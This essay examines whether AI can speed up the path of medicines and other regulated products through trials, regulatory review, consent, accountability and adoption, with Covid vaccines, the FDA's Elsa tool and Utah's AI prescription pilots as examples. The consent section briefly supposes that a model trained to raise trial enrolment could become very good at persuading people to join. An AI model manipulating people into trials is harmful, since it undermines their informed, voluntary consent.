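Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. The American company Moderna and its government partners settled on a vaccine design two days later, and the first volunteer received an injection on 16 March. Phase 3 began on 27 July. The FDA authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. The previous record for developing a new vaccine, set by the mumps vaccine in the 1960s, was about four years.

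The large trials were no smaller than usual. Moderna's had about 30,000 volunteers and Pfizer's about 44,000. The companies and the government saved time in other ways:

- **Overlapped:** Moderna tested its vaccine in people while animal studies were still going on, and started Phase 3 before Phase 2 had finished. Pfizer put all three phases under one protocol. The FDA reviewed data as they arrived.
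- **Paid for in advance:** The US government gave Moderna nearly $1 billion for development and ordered 100 million doses for $1.5 billion before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Factories could therefore start production during the trials.
- **Cut:** For emergency authorisation, the FDA accepted a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose. It wanted at least six for full approval, which Pfizer's vaccine received in August 2021.

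Some of the work was also already done. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years and knew which protein to target, and Moderna had safety data from its earlier vaccines of the same type.

High infection rates did the rest. A vaccine trial ends when enough people have caught the disease to compare the two groups, and the expected number of cases is simple to calculate:

cases = people × yearly infection rate × years

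In the placebo group of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine trial, people fell ill at a rate of 56.5 per 1,000 a year. At that rate, 15,000 people would produce the 185 cases in the published results in about two and a half months. If the virus had been a tenth as common, it would have taken more than two years. In Liberia in 2015, researchers planned to test Ebola vaccines on more than 27,000 people but had to stop at 1,500 because the epidemic was ending.

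The Covid-19 vaccines are strong evidence that development doesn't have to take the usual ten years. Designing the vaccine took days, and most of the time saved came from starting each step before the previous one had finished. Overlapping the steps is expensive because most candidates fail, and the money spent on their later steps is lost. A government will pay for this when a disease is shutting down the economy, but not for every new asthma drug. AI could make overlapping cheaper by picking candidates that fail less often, so companies would waste less on factories and trials they turned out not to need.

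Money couldn't speed up everything. Novavax received about $1.6 billion from the same American programme, but manufacturing problems delayed its vaccine, which wasn't authorised until July 2022. The short follow-up also couldn't show how long protection would last, and a rare inflammation of the heart, mainly in young men, was discovered only after millions of people had been vaccinated. Much also depended on the virus. An HIV vaccine trial in South Africa followed about 5,400 people for more than three years, until early 2020, and found that the vaccine gave no protection.

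### The time a disease takes

Average trial lengths vary widely between diseases. *Pipeline progress and portfolio management of the top 30 pharma companies* reports that from 2000 to 2020, trials averaged 3.9 years for drugs against cancer and immune disorders, 2.1 years for infections and 1.1 years for eye and ear diseases. Many infections clear up or get worse within weeks, so most of those 2.1 years must usually have been spent on something other than waiting to see how the infection developed.

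Suppose that starting a trial takes 6 months, recruitment 16 and analysis 2, and that AI and new rules then cut all three to a quarter:

| What the trial measures | Follow-up of the last patient | Total now | Total with everything else cut to a quarter | Speedup | Limit if everything else took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure of a bladder infection | 2 weeks | 24.5 months | 6.5 months | 3.8 | 49 |
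| Decline in early Alzheimer's disease | 18 months | 42 months | 24 months | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Five-year survival in cancer | 60 months | 84 months | 66 months | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Biology sets almost no limit on how far the infection trial can be shortened, and a tenfold acceleration is at least conceivable. The other two trials cannot be accelerated that much unless their follow-up gets shorter.

Clinical trials can be shorter when the medicine is more effective. In the main trial of lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2023, patients on placebo got worse by 1.66 points on an 18-point scale, and those on the drug by 1.21 points. Showing that 0.45-point difference took about 1,800 patients and 18 months. A drug that stopped the decline completely from the first day would have produced the same difference in about five months. If AI finds medicines with much larger effects, their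 trials will therefore be shorter under the same standard of proof.

Prevention trials are harder to shorten. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia in healthy people can't show a benefit until some of those on placebo develop it, which may take many years however good the drug is. Researchers can get enough cases sooner by enrolling more people or choosing those at high risk, but a shorter trial still wouldn't reveal harms that take ten years to emerge.

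Trials that measure five-year survival can be shortened the least, because nobody can observe that outcome in less than five years. A regulator can let a company sell the drug after one or two years of good results, on condition that the trial continues. Patients then get the drug sooner, but for several years nobody knows how much longer it helps people live.

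## Can AI speed up regulatory review and certification?

After the last trial ends, a company still needs permission to sell its medicine. In the United States, it sends the FDA an application that can run to more than 100,000 pages, and a team of doctors, statisticians, chemists and other specialists checks whether the evidence supports the company's claims. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, reviewing a new medicine takes about 7,850 hours of staff time, which is nearly four years of work for one person. Because a team shares the work, most reviews take 8 to 12 months.

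| What reviewers do | Mostly reading, writing and calculating? | What else the step waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the application is complete | Yes | Little, though the FDA allows itself 60 days |
| Re-analyse the trial data | Yes | Usable data files |
| Ask the company questions | Partly | The company's answers, and sometimes new tests |
| Inspect factories and trial sites | No | Inspectors, travel and repairs |
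| Weigh benefits against risks | Partly | Meetings, and sometimes outside advisers |
| Agree on the label and sign | Partly | Negotiation with the company and an official's decision |

The deadlines come from an agreement with drug companies, which pay fees towards the cost of reviews. After the first 60 days, the FDA aims to decide on 90 per cent of new medicines within 10 months, or within 6 months for priority medicines. It can add three months if the company sends major new data. Before Congress introduced the fees in 1992, reviews often took more than two years. The fees paid for more reviewers, and by the end of the decade a standard review took about a year.

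### Elsa and HALO

In June 2025 the FDA gave all its staff an AI assistant called Elsa. It summarises reports of side effects, compares labels, writes code and helps choose which sites to inspect first. Reviewers initially had to upload the documents they wanted it to read. In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0, which can also analyse data and draw charts, along with a platform called HALO that combines more than 40 data systems. The agency has begun connecting the two so that reviewers can query its records directly.

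In *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes*, Wagner reports the FDA's claim that tasks which used to take reviewers two to three days now take six minutes with Elsa. Wagner doesn't name the tasks or say whether the six minutes include checking the result. The title overstates the claim, which is about single tasks and not whole submissions.

Elsa's output needs checking because early users reported that it invented studies and misrepresented real ones (Athni, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, 2026). Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, replied that Elsa can't do this when it has to cite documents from a library, though it can otherwise (Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, *FDA*, 2025). Citations do make invented studies easy to catch, but his assurance was too strong because an AI can still misread a real study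 it cites.

The FDA has meanwhile lost many of the staff who would do the checking. Its two main centres for reviewing medicines lost nearly 1,000 more staff than they gained in the last quarter of fiscal 2025, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026.

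The FDA's leaders have changed too. Marty Makary, the commissioner who championed Elsa, resigned in 2026, and Walsh also left. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) quotes a regulatory specialist who found it unclear who now runs the agency's AI work. On 30 November the government named Sara Brenner as the next acting commissioner, after withdrawing its nominee for the permanent post (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

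### Have reviews become shorter?

The published figures show no reduction in total review time so far. These are the median times from application to first approval, in months, with the last three years still estimates:

| Fiscal year | Priority applications | Standard applications |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| 2022 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 2023 | 8.0 | 15.0 |
| 2024 | 8.0 | 11.9 |
| 2025 | 8.0 | 12.0 |

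Fiscal 2025 ended in September 2025, so these figures cover only Elsa's first four months and none of Elsa 4.0. A later improvement is still possible. Staff hours per new medicine rose slightly, from 7,718 to 7,849, but the FDA averages them over three years, which would hide most of any recent saving.

Elsa may also have helped a smaller staff keep up. Reviewers met nearly all their deadlines for the 53 new medicines approved in 2025. However, The FDA Group also cites an RBC Capital Markets analysis of a wider set of approvals, which found that only 78 per cent came on time in the second half of the year, down from the usual 85 to 90 per cent. RBC blamed the staff shortage. Approval times can also leave out some delays. Jungman, who used to work at the agency, told PharmaVoice that overworked reviewers could use a rejection letter to buy time.

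Reviewers tend to finish close to the deadline. In fiscal 2025 the FDA received and approved 11 priority products that had the full eight months for review. One took 6.2 months, and the other ten took between 7.3 and 8.0. Producing a summary for a reviewer in six minutes therefore doesn't bring the decision forward unless managers also reschedule the inspections, meetings and negotiations that follow. The current goals run until September 2027, and the next agreement would be a natural place to shorten the deadlines if AI saves labour.

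The FDA tried to speed up its reviews through a voucher programme that Makary launched in 2025, aiming to decide on selected medicines within one to two months. The first approval took two months, though it was for making an old antibiotic in the United States. The agency had quietly shelved the programme by November 2026, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

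### Six minutes in a twelve-month review

Suppose the claim is right and a task that took 20 working hours now takes six minutes, which is 200 times as fast. Suppose also that such tasks account for 30 per cent of a 12-month review, a figure invented for this example because nobody has published the real one. By Amdahl's law, the review would then take 8.4 months, a speedup of 1.43. Reducing the time for these tasks to zero would save less than one more day.

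If a reviewer spends two hours checking each six-minute result, the task is only about 9.5 times as fast as before, but the whole review still takes just 8.8 months. The checking adds 11 days, against a saving of more than three months, so the FDA would gain very little by skipping it.

The calculation assumes that the other steps must wait for these tasks. If reviewers do their reading while an inspector visits the factory, faster reading saves labour but doesn't lead to an earlier decision. The FDA could use the saved labour to make up for lost staff or to examine doubtful evidence more closely. It is less likely to approve many more medicines, because it receives only about 75 applications for new medicines a year, and that number depends on how many medicines get through trials.

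In the example of the 12-year medicine, review takes one year. Instant review would cut the total to 11 years, making the pipeline 1.09 times as fast, while an 8.4-month review would make it only 1.03 times as fast. Review matters more once the other stages shrink. If discovery were ten times faster and trials took half as long, the medicine would take 5.15 years, and instant review would then make the pipeline 1.24 times as fast.

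### Nuclear reactors

Approval takes longer for nuclear reactors. NuScale Power, which designs small reactors, submitted a 12,000-page application to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at the end of 2016. NRC staff finished their technical review in August 2020, about three and a half years after accepting the application. The formal rule certifying the design took until January 2023. Using AI to read the application faster would not have shortened those last two and a half years.

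Faster licensing speeds up a nuclear project less when the reactor takes longer to build. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence for two new reactors in March 2008, received it in February 2012 and began commercial operation of the first in July 2023. Licensing took a quarter of those 15 years, so an instant licence would have made the project 1.33 times as fast. For a small reactor with a three-and-a-half-year review followed by three years of construction, an instant licence would more than halve the time from application to operation.

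In May 2025 an executive order told the NRC to set a deadline of no more than 18 months for deciding on a new reactor. The staff had originally scheduled 27 months for their safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming, but completed it in about 18, in December 2025. AI may be helping. In June 2026 the NRC's deputy chief AI officer said it was taking months off licensing reviews (Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). AI's contribution is hard to separate from the deadline's, since both arrived at about the same time. Applicants use AI as well. In 2025 Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a tool that drafts the safety reports reactor companies must submit.

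Reusing old evidence may save more time than reading new evidence faster. NuScale's second design, a more powerful version of the first, won approval in less than two years. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies support an application with test data from government demonstration reactors. Companies must still identify any differences from those reactors in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). AI should be good at finding such differences across thousands of pages, but engineers would still have to judge whether they matter.

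The rules themselves may also change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes it as possibly the most consequential in a generation.

### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates that certifying a new type of aircraft takes five to nine years. Boeing's 787 took about eight, and FAA specialists spent some 200,000 hours on it, about 25 times as many as the FDA spends on a medicine. But for most of those years the manufacturer is still designing, building and testing the aircraft while the FAA checks each part of the evidence, so instant paperwork would bring an airliner into service much less than eight years sooner.

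The slowest steps are physical. Boeing's 787 first flew in December 2009 and received its certificate 20 months later. The 777X first flew in January 2020, and in October 2025 Boeing postponed the first delivery to 2027. In between, test aircraft developed cracks in a part that connects the engine to the wing. AI might have predicted such a fault, but once engineers had found it, they had to redesign the part and test it again.

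Simulation could replace some of these tests. American rules already let a manufacturer prove by calculation that a structure is strong enough, but only for types of structure where experience has shown the method to be reliable. AI would therefore help soonest with aircraft that resemble existing ones, and least with the most original designs.

The law puts more time pressure on the manufacturer than on the FAA. An application to certify an airliner normally expires after five years, and a company that needs longer may have to meet newer safety rules. The FAA's 2024 plan for AI deals mainly with the safety of AI used in aviation. There seem to be no published measurements of time saved by using AI to certify an aircraft.

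| | New medicine | Nuclear reactor | Airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical or recent time for approval | 8 to 12 months | 1.5 to 4 years | 5 to 9 years, overlapping with development |
| Deadline | 6 or 10 months after a 60-day check | 18 months, under the 2025 order | None for the FAA, while the application expires after 5 years |
| What AI can't shorten by reading faster | Inspections and company replies | Hearings, formal rules and construction | Flight tests and redesign |

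The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much harm a poor review can do. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf did much of the review of a new flight control system. An early safety document listed 0.6 degrees as the most the system could move the aircraft's tail at one time, but the final version of the system could move it 2.5 degrees. The system also relied on a single sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people, and American authorities grounded the aircraft for 20 months. An AI might well have noticed the discrepancy between the two figures if it had access to all of Boeing's engineering files, but it might not have if it saw only what the company had submitted.

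### Errors, skills and floods of paper

AI in a regulator's office could repeat a mistake many times. Athni warns that an error in finding or summarising a document could spread through the review process now that HALO combines the FDA's data. Companies could also check their applications with the same AI that the regulator uses. Suppose each check misses one flaw in ten. If the misses are independent, one flaw in 100 gets past both checks, but if both checks miss the same flaws, one in ten does. A regulator can reduce this risk by using a different model from the applicant's and by having people examine a random sample of the original data.

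Reviewers may also lose the skill to do that, which is another of Athni's concerns. Some evidence comes from a 2025 study of Polish doctors who had begun using AI during colonoscopies. The share of examinations without AI in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28 to 22 per cent, though the study couldn't rule out other causes, such as a heavier workload. A regulator could guard against this loss of skill by having staff review some applications without AI, and could test reviewers with applications that contain planted errors.

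AI also makes it easier to write applications, petitions and public comments, which Wagner says are already flooding agencies. A flood of applications is unlikely for new medicines, because a company has to run trials and then pay a fee of more than $4 million to apply, but it can happen with cheaper products. By a deadline in September 2020, long before Elsa, companies had asked the FDA to authorise more than 6 million tobacco products, most of them for e-cigarettes. The FDA refused to consider about 4.5 million of these, all from one company, because the applications lacked an adequate environmental assessment.

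AI could do many more easy checks like that one, but the applications that pass still need a proper review. The law generally gives the FDA 180 days to decide on a new tobacco product. R Street Institute's *From Queue to Quality*, which argues for AI-assisted reviews, notes that the agency's tobacco centre has a history of taking years. When applications are waiting in a long queue, saving labour shortens the wait, so AI could help tobacco reviews more than drug reviews.

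Companies could also challenge decisions because a reviewer used AI, and Wagner expects this to come up in appeals, especially after a rejection. American courts can overturn a decision if the agency ignored important evidence or failed to explain its reasoning, so a rejection based on an invented study could be overturned. The FDA can protect itself by recording what Elsa produced, which sources it cited and who checked them. This takes some time, but much less than losing in court and reviewing the medicine again.

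Wagner also expects benefits, including more consistent treatment of companies. An AI can apply the same standard to thousands of submissions, whereas two reviewers may disagree. But that standard may change slightly after an update, and the FDA has already moved Elsa from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini. To keep the standard steady, the agency would have to run old cases through each new model and compare the results.

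Catching flaws before a company applies could save more time than reading applications faster. Of the standard applications that companies filed in fiscal 2024, 68 per cent won approval at the first attempt. Suppose each of the others needs six months of repairs and another six-month review. The average delay across all applications would then be nearly four months, and an AI that helped companies find half of these problems before applying would save almost two. It could help with missing analyses and contradictory tables, but not with a factory that fails inspection or a medicine that doesn't work.

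Regulators can also start before the application is complete. In 2018 the FDA approved a wider use of the breast cancer drug Kisqali less than a month after the company applied, because reviewers had already begun to analyse the trial data. Walsh told RAPS that the agency aimed to move towards receiving and reviewing applications in real time. Reviewers can't judge the main result of a trial until it is over, but they can check the manufacturing data, the animal studies and the earlier trials while it is running. If this left only a month of work at the end, the 12-year medicine would arrive 11 months sooner, almost as soon as with instant review.

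The drawback is wasted work, since many medicines fail in Phase 3 and the FDA would already have begun to review them. A tool like Elsa could save time as well as labour here, because if AI did most of the early reading, the agency could start reviews early without wasting as much staff work on medicines that later failed.

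## Must some stages stay human?

Even if AI did all the reading, writing and calculating in an innovation pipeline, people might still have four jobs. Researchers need to test some products on human bodies, and those people must consent. Somebody may have to decide whether a product goes ahead and answer for that decision, and somebody may have to check the machine's work. The need for a person can be factual, because nothing else does the job as well. It can be legal, and a legislature can then remove it. Or it can be moral, because leaving people out would be wrong even if a machine did the job perfectly.

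Medicines must be tested in people mainly because no animal or computer model predicts well enough what they will do to patients. American rules already make an exception where testing a treatment's effectiveness in people would be unethical. Since 2002 the FDA has been able to approve treatments for threats such as smallpox and anthrax if they work in animals and are safe in people. It approved the smallpox drug tecovirimat this way in 2018. The drug had protected monkeys from mpox, a related disease, but in a 2024 trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo it healed patients' mpox no faster than placebo. It may still work against smallpox, but the result shows the risk of relying on animal tests. If AI could predict trial results reliably, regulators would have reason to widen the exception, though demonstrating that reliability would take many completed trials.

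### The rules on consent

Consent protects a person's authority over their own body, whether or not it improves the results. In 1947, American judges in Nuremberg convicted German doctors of murderous experiments on prisoners and set out ten principles for research on people, known as *The Nuremberg Code*. Under the Code, voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". Everyone who starts, directs or carries out an experiment must personally make sure the consent is sound, and can't delegate that duty "with impunity".

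The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 and last revised it in 2024. The declaration requires an ethics committee to approve a study before it begins. A doctor or another qualified person must make sure each participant has understood the information about the study before asking for consent. Researchers remain responsible for protecting participants even after they consent, and the 2024 version makes clear that the principles also apply in public health emergencies.

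In the United States, the Common Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019) governs most federally funded research on people. It requires an investigator to obtain consent and give people enough opportunity to discuss the study and think it over. The consent form can't ask them to give up the right to sue for negligence. Outside studies of public benefit programmes, an ethics review board can waive consent only if, among other conditions, the research carries no more than minimal risk and couldn't practicably be done without the waiver. A trial of a new medicine would rarely qualify. The FDA has similar rules for the trials it regulates, with narrow exceptions such as emergency research on unconscious patients.

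European law is more explicit about the need for a person. Under the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, a qualified member of the research team must interview each participant, check that they have understood, and sign the consent form alongside them.

### What AI can do about consent

Suppose a model could predict with 99 per cent accuracy whether a patient would agree to join a trial. A hospital that enrolled patients based on these predictions would nearly always do what they would have chosen, but none of them would have consented. Being sure that a friend would lend you their car doesn't give you permission to take it either. Using predictions is easier to defend when a patient can't decide. In 2024 the philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a model on a person's writings and past choices to help relatives judge which treatment that person would have wanted.

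Asking for consent is easier to share with a machine than giving it. Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Consent-GPT*, point out that surgeons already leave much of the conversation to junior doctors, who often lack the time and knowledge to do it well. The surgeon stays responsible, and could remain so if an AI did the explaining. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* describes a survey in which members of the British public read the same consent conversation. Most accepted the consent as valid when told an AI had led the conversation, though fewer than when told a doctor had.

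AI could also improve on current consent practice. Many ethics review boards want consent forms that a 13-year-old could read, but *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models* cites repeated findings that forms are much harder than that. A model can rewrite or translate them and answer questions at any hour. *RESPECT*, which presents a conversational system for explaining studies, suggests that such tools may help people who feel pressure to please a doctor. But *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* notes that AI answers can be accurate but lack empathy, and warns of undue influence. A model trained to raise enrolment might become very good at persuading people to join. Hospitals should therefore judge these tools by how well patients understand the risks, not by how many sign.

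AI can also prepare the ethics review board's work. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, tested whether two OpenAI models could find a study's aims, design, risks and benefits in Japanese research documents. The board still has to judge whether the risks are acceptable. American rules require a board to have at least five members of varying backgrounds, and the FDA's version in the Code of Federal Regulations mentions sensitivity to community attitudes. The judgement takes a meeting, but most of the months that boards add to a trial come from queues and duplicate reviews.

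### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately expose them to the pathogen. This can save a great deal of time. When British researchers put the Covid-19 virus into the noses of 36 young volunteers in 2021, about half became infected within days. At that rate, a placebo group of 50 would produce 25 infections in a week or two. At the rate of illness in Moderna's Covid-19 trial, an ordinary trial with a placebo group of the same size would need almost nine years to record 25 cases of illness.

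In March 2020, Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid-19 vaccines. They argued that young, healthy volunteers would face a low risk, comparable to other risks people are allowed to take to help strangers. About 3 in 10,000 living kidney donors die from the operation. For people in their twenties, the risk of dying from Covid-19 was probably around 1 in 10,000, so there was about a 1 per cent chance that at least one of 100 volunteers would die. A vaccine that arrived a month sooner could have saved thousands of lives.

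Critics replied that doctors had no cure to offer in 2020 and knew little about lasting effects, so they couldn't properly describe the risk. Young volunteers also couldn't show whether a vaccine protected the old. Because 100 people are too few to reveal rare side effects, researchers would still have had to vaccinate thousands to check its safety. The Nuremberg Code forbids experiments where there is reason to believe that death or disabling injury will occur, except perhaps when the experimenters are also subjects. A risk of 1 in 10,000 is probably too low for that rule to apply, but the Code also requires that no other method could produce the results.

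Other methods were faster. The British study infected its first volunteer in March 2021, three months after the first vaccines came into use, because researchers had to prepare the virus, plan the doses and get approval. Challenge trials have done better with diseases that doctors can cure. In 2016 the FDA approved the cholera vaccine Vaxchora largely on the basis of a trial in which 134 volunteers swallowed cholera bacteria. If AI helps find cures for more infections, researchers could ethically use challenge trials for more vaccines.

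Paying trial participants also raises questions about consent. Hogan Lovells' *FDA moves to accelerate US clinical development as OIG weighs new protection* (2026) reports that American officials are considering new legal protection for such payments, including those for travel, childcare and completing the trial. Payments could speed up recruitment, but large ones might lead poor people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

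### Who answers for a decision?

Even if AI became better than the FDA's staff at predicting which medicines do more good than harm, some philosophers would object to letting it decide which to approve. A regulator's decision binds people who had no part in it, such as a patient who can't get a rejected drug. On this view, those people are owed reasons, a way to contest the decision, and somebody who has to answer for it. Kate Vredenburgh argues in "The Right to Explanation" (2022) that people need explanations to look after their own interests, because someone who doesn't know why a decision went against them can't correct a mistake or do better next time. Seth Lazar adds that citizens can't tell whether officials are using their power legitimately unless the officials can explain how they use it.

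From 2015, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used an automated calculation to claim that people had been overpaid benefits. It spread their yearly income evenly over the year, even if they had worked for only part of it, and left them to prove they didn't owe the money. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. A more accurate AI would have made fewer mistakes than this simple arithmetic, but anyone it wrongly charged would still have needed a way to object.

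European law gives people some of these rights. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where it allows exceptions, people can usually still ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision. The AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, and requires that people be able to override such systems. Many of its high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone them. Because these rights belong to individuals, a patient whom software excluded from a trial might be able to use them, but a drug company whose application was rejected would have to rely on ordinary administrative law.

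None of this requires a person to make every decision. An AI could decide immediately and give its reasons, and a human panel could hear objections. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argued in "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020) that people may have a better claim to a well-calibrated machine decision than to a human one, because human judges and officials are also often biased and hard to understand. Accountability is harder to automate because nobody can sack an AI or vote it out. But a named official can answer for a system that makes thousands of decisions, as a minister does for civil servants they have never met.

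Delay also has victims, though they are usually harder to identify. If a medicine would save 10,000 lives a year, each month of waiting means about 830 more deaths, and each day about 27. This is a strong argument against leaving an application in a queue for a month, but a much weaker one against a one-day meeting at which experts might notice a fatal side effect.

### When a signature is only a formality

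A law that requires a person to sign off on a decision can't easily ensure that the person thinks about it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna defended the system as a way to pay doctors faster.

People who take their time can also defer too much to AI. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the right assessment 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

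Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect of them. A human sign-off can then make a faulty system look safe and leave the person who signed to take the blame. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, even though the lender formally decides.

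It makes sense to ask what a human check catches before requiring it. A reviewer may be worth waiting for if they have the time, the original evidence and the power to refuse. A reviewer who approves everything adds delay but no safety, and the time would be better spent examining a few cases properly.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which doctors gradually withdraw from prescribing. An app from Nolla Health photographs an adult's face, collects their medical history and selects from a list of approved acne creams and gels. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the app refers severe or complex cases to a human doctor.

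| Patients | What doctors do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Up to the 500th | Review every prescription afterwards | 8 weeks |
| Everyone after that | Check a weekly sample | Until the pilot ends |

The schedule of reviews comes from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports that the company instead describes a monthly sample of 10 per cent, plus every case involving a side effect. To move to the next stage, the app must agree with doctors at least 95 per cent of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve in writing. The app can't reach the last stage before late December 2026.

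These tests are reasonable for acne cream but would be weak for a dangerous drug. If none of 500 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 6 in 1,000. Later sampling would catch a common fault fairly quickly but could miss a rare one for months. A sample of 100 prescriptions would include at least one bad one 63 per cent of the time if one in 100 were bad, but only 10 per cent of the time if one in 1,000 were.

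Utah has found a way to keep someone accountable without a doctor's signature. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for running the service and forbids it from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. This gives an injured patient someone to sue, but it doesn't settle whether the service complies with federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA review.

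Doctors had already objected to an earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, because the board had learned of it only after the launch and believed that every refill needs clinical judgement. The state refused. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials pointed out that doctors were still approving every renewal and that practising doctors had reviewed the plan. The board was right to want a say before the launch, but its claim about clinical judgement is partly empirical, and comparing the AI's decisions with doctors' is a good way to test that part.

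Nolla says its app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. If each of two doctors spends five minutes on each of the first 100 patients, they will need about 17 hours in all. Patients normally wait much longer than that for an appointment, so most of the time can be saved even if a doctor still approves each prescription. Removing the doctor matters more for cost and volume. For a million patients, the same two checks would take about 167,000 hours.

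### How much time people need

The same distinction between latency and labour applies to a medicine. Suppose everything in the 12-year example took no time except the steps below, whose lengths are illustrative:

| What remains | Time | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Observing patients in one trial | 18 months | 8 |
| A week for participants to consider each of three trials | 3 weeks | 209 |
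| Four two-day meetings to approve the trials and the medicine | 8 days | 548 |
| All of these | About 19 months | 7.6 |

The limit on speedup therefore comes almost entirely from the time needed to observe patients' bodies. Consent and accountable decisions hardly lower it if participants are available and officials meet when the evidence is ready. Consent can cause longer delays when people refuse and researchers have to find others. Writing a new rule takes longer than deciding a single case because the people it will bind need time to respond. For example, the FDA gave the public a month to comment on its plan to speed up INDs.

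Checking could limit throughput if people had to examine everything AI produced. Sampling avoids this, because checking 1,000 well-chosen cases measures the error rate about as precisely whether the AI has made 100,000 decisions or 10 million. But sampling doesn't protect patients whose cases nobody checks, so it suits mistakes that are mild and easy to reverse, such as prescribing the wrong acne cream. Approving a new medicine is a single decision that may affect millions of people, and a few days of human scrutiny add little to the years of trials before it.

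## Does adoption hold back what automated research produces?

An approved medicine helps nobody until a doctor prescribes it, somebody pays for it and a patient takes it. The 12-year example allowed half a year for launch, enough to reach the first patients but not most of them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that getting people to use new technology is the slowest part of the process and will delay AI's effects however fast research becomes. They set out the argument in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* and have since defended it in a newsletter of the same name.

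### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they compare it with electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Their essay separates four processes. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as language models. Innovation, which they define more narrowly than Schumpeter did, is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, and it may require changes to company structures, social norms and laws.

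In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan illustrates a similar sequence with software:

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models improve | Computing power and new ideas |
| Products | Companies build coding agents | Models that can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn to work with agents | Habits and learning time |
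| Adaptation | Firms perhaps write their own software instead of buying it | Reorganising companies, jobs and laws |

Narayanan expects adaptation to take decades, as it did when factories switched to electric motors, and thinks it has hardly begun even in software.

The number of people using AI can overstate how much has changed. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day, according to a 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology. Then GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a success for product design. It also shows that a barrier to adoption can disappear quickly when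 removing it takes only a better default setting.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI could speed up the invention of AI methods without limit. For example, an AI that designed a better successor would still have to wait for clinical trials. In the 2026 talk, Narayanan lists four barriers to wider use: unreliable models, the work of connecting them to existing systems, unwritten professional knowledge, and regulation. Narayanan argues that no laboratory can remove these barriers with its next model, but that people will gradually overcome them. Narayanan therefore expects that AI would transform the economy within a couple of decades even if models stopped improving.

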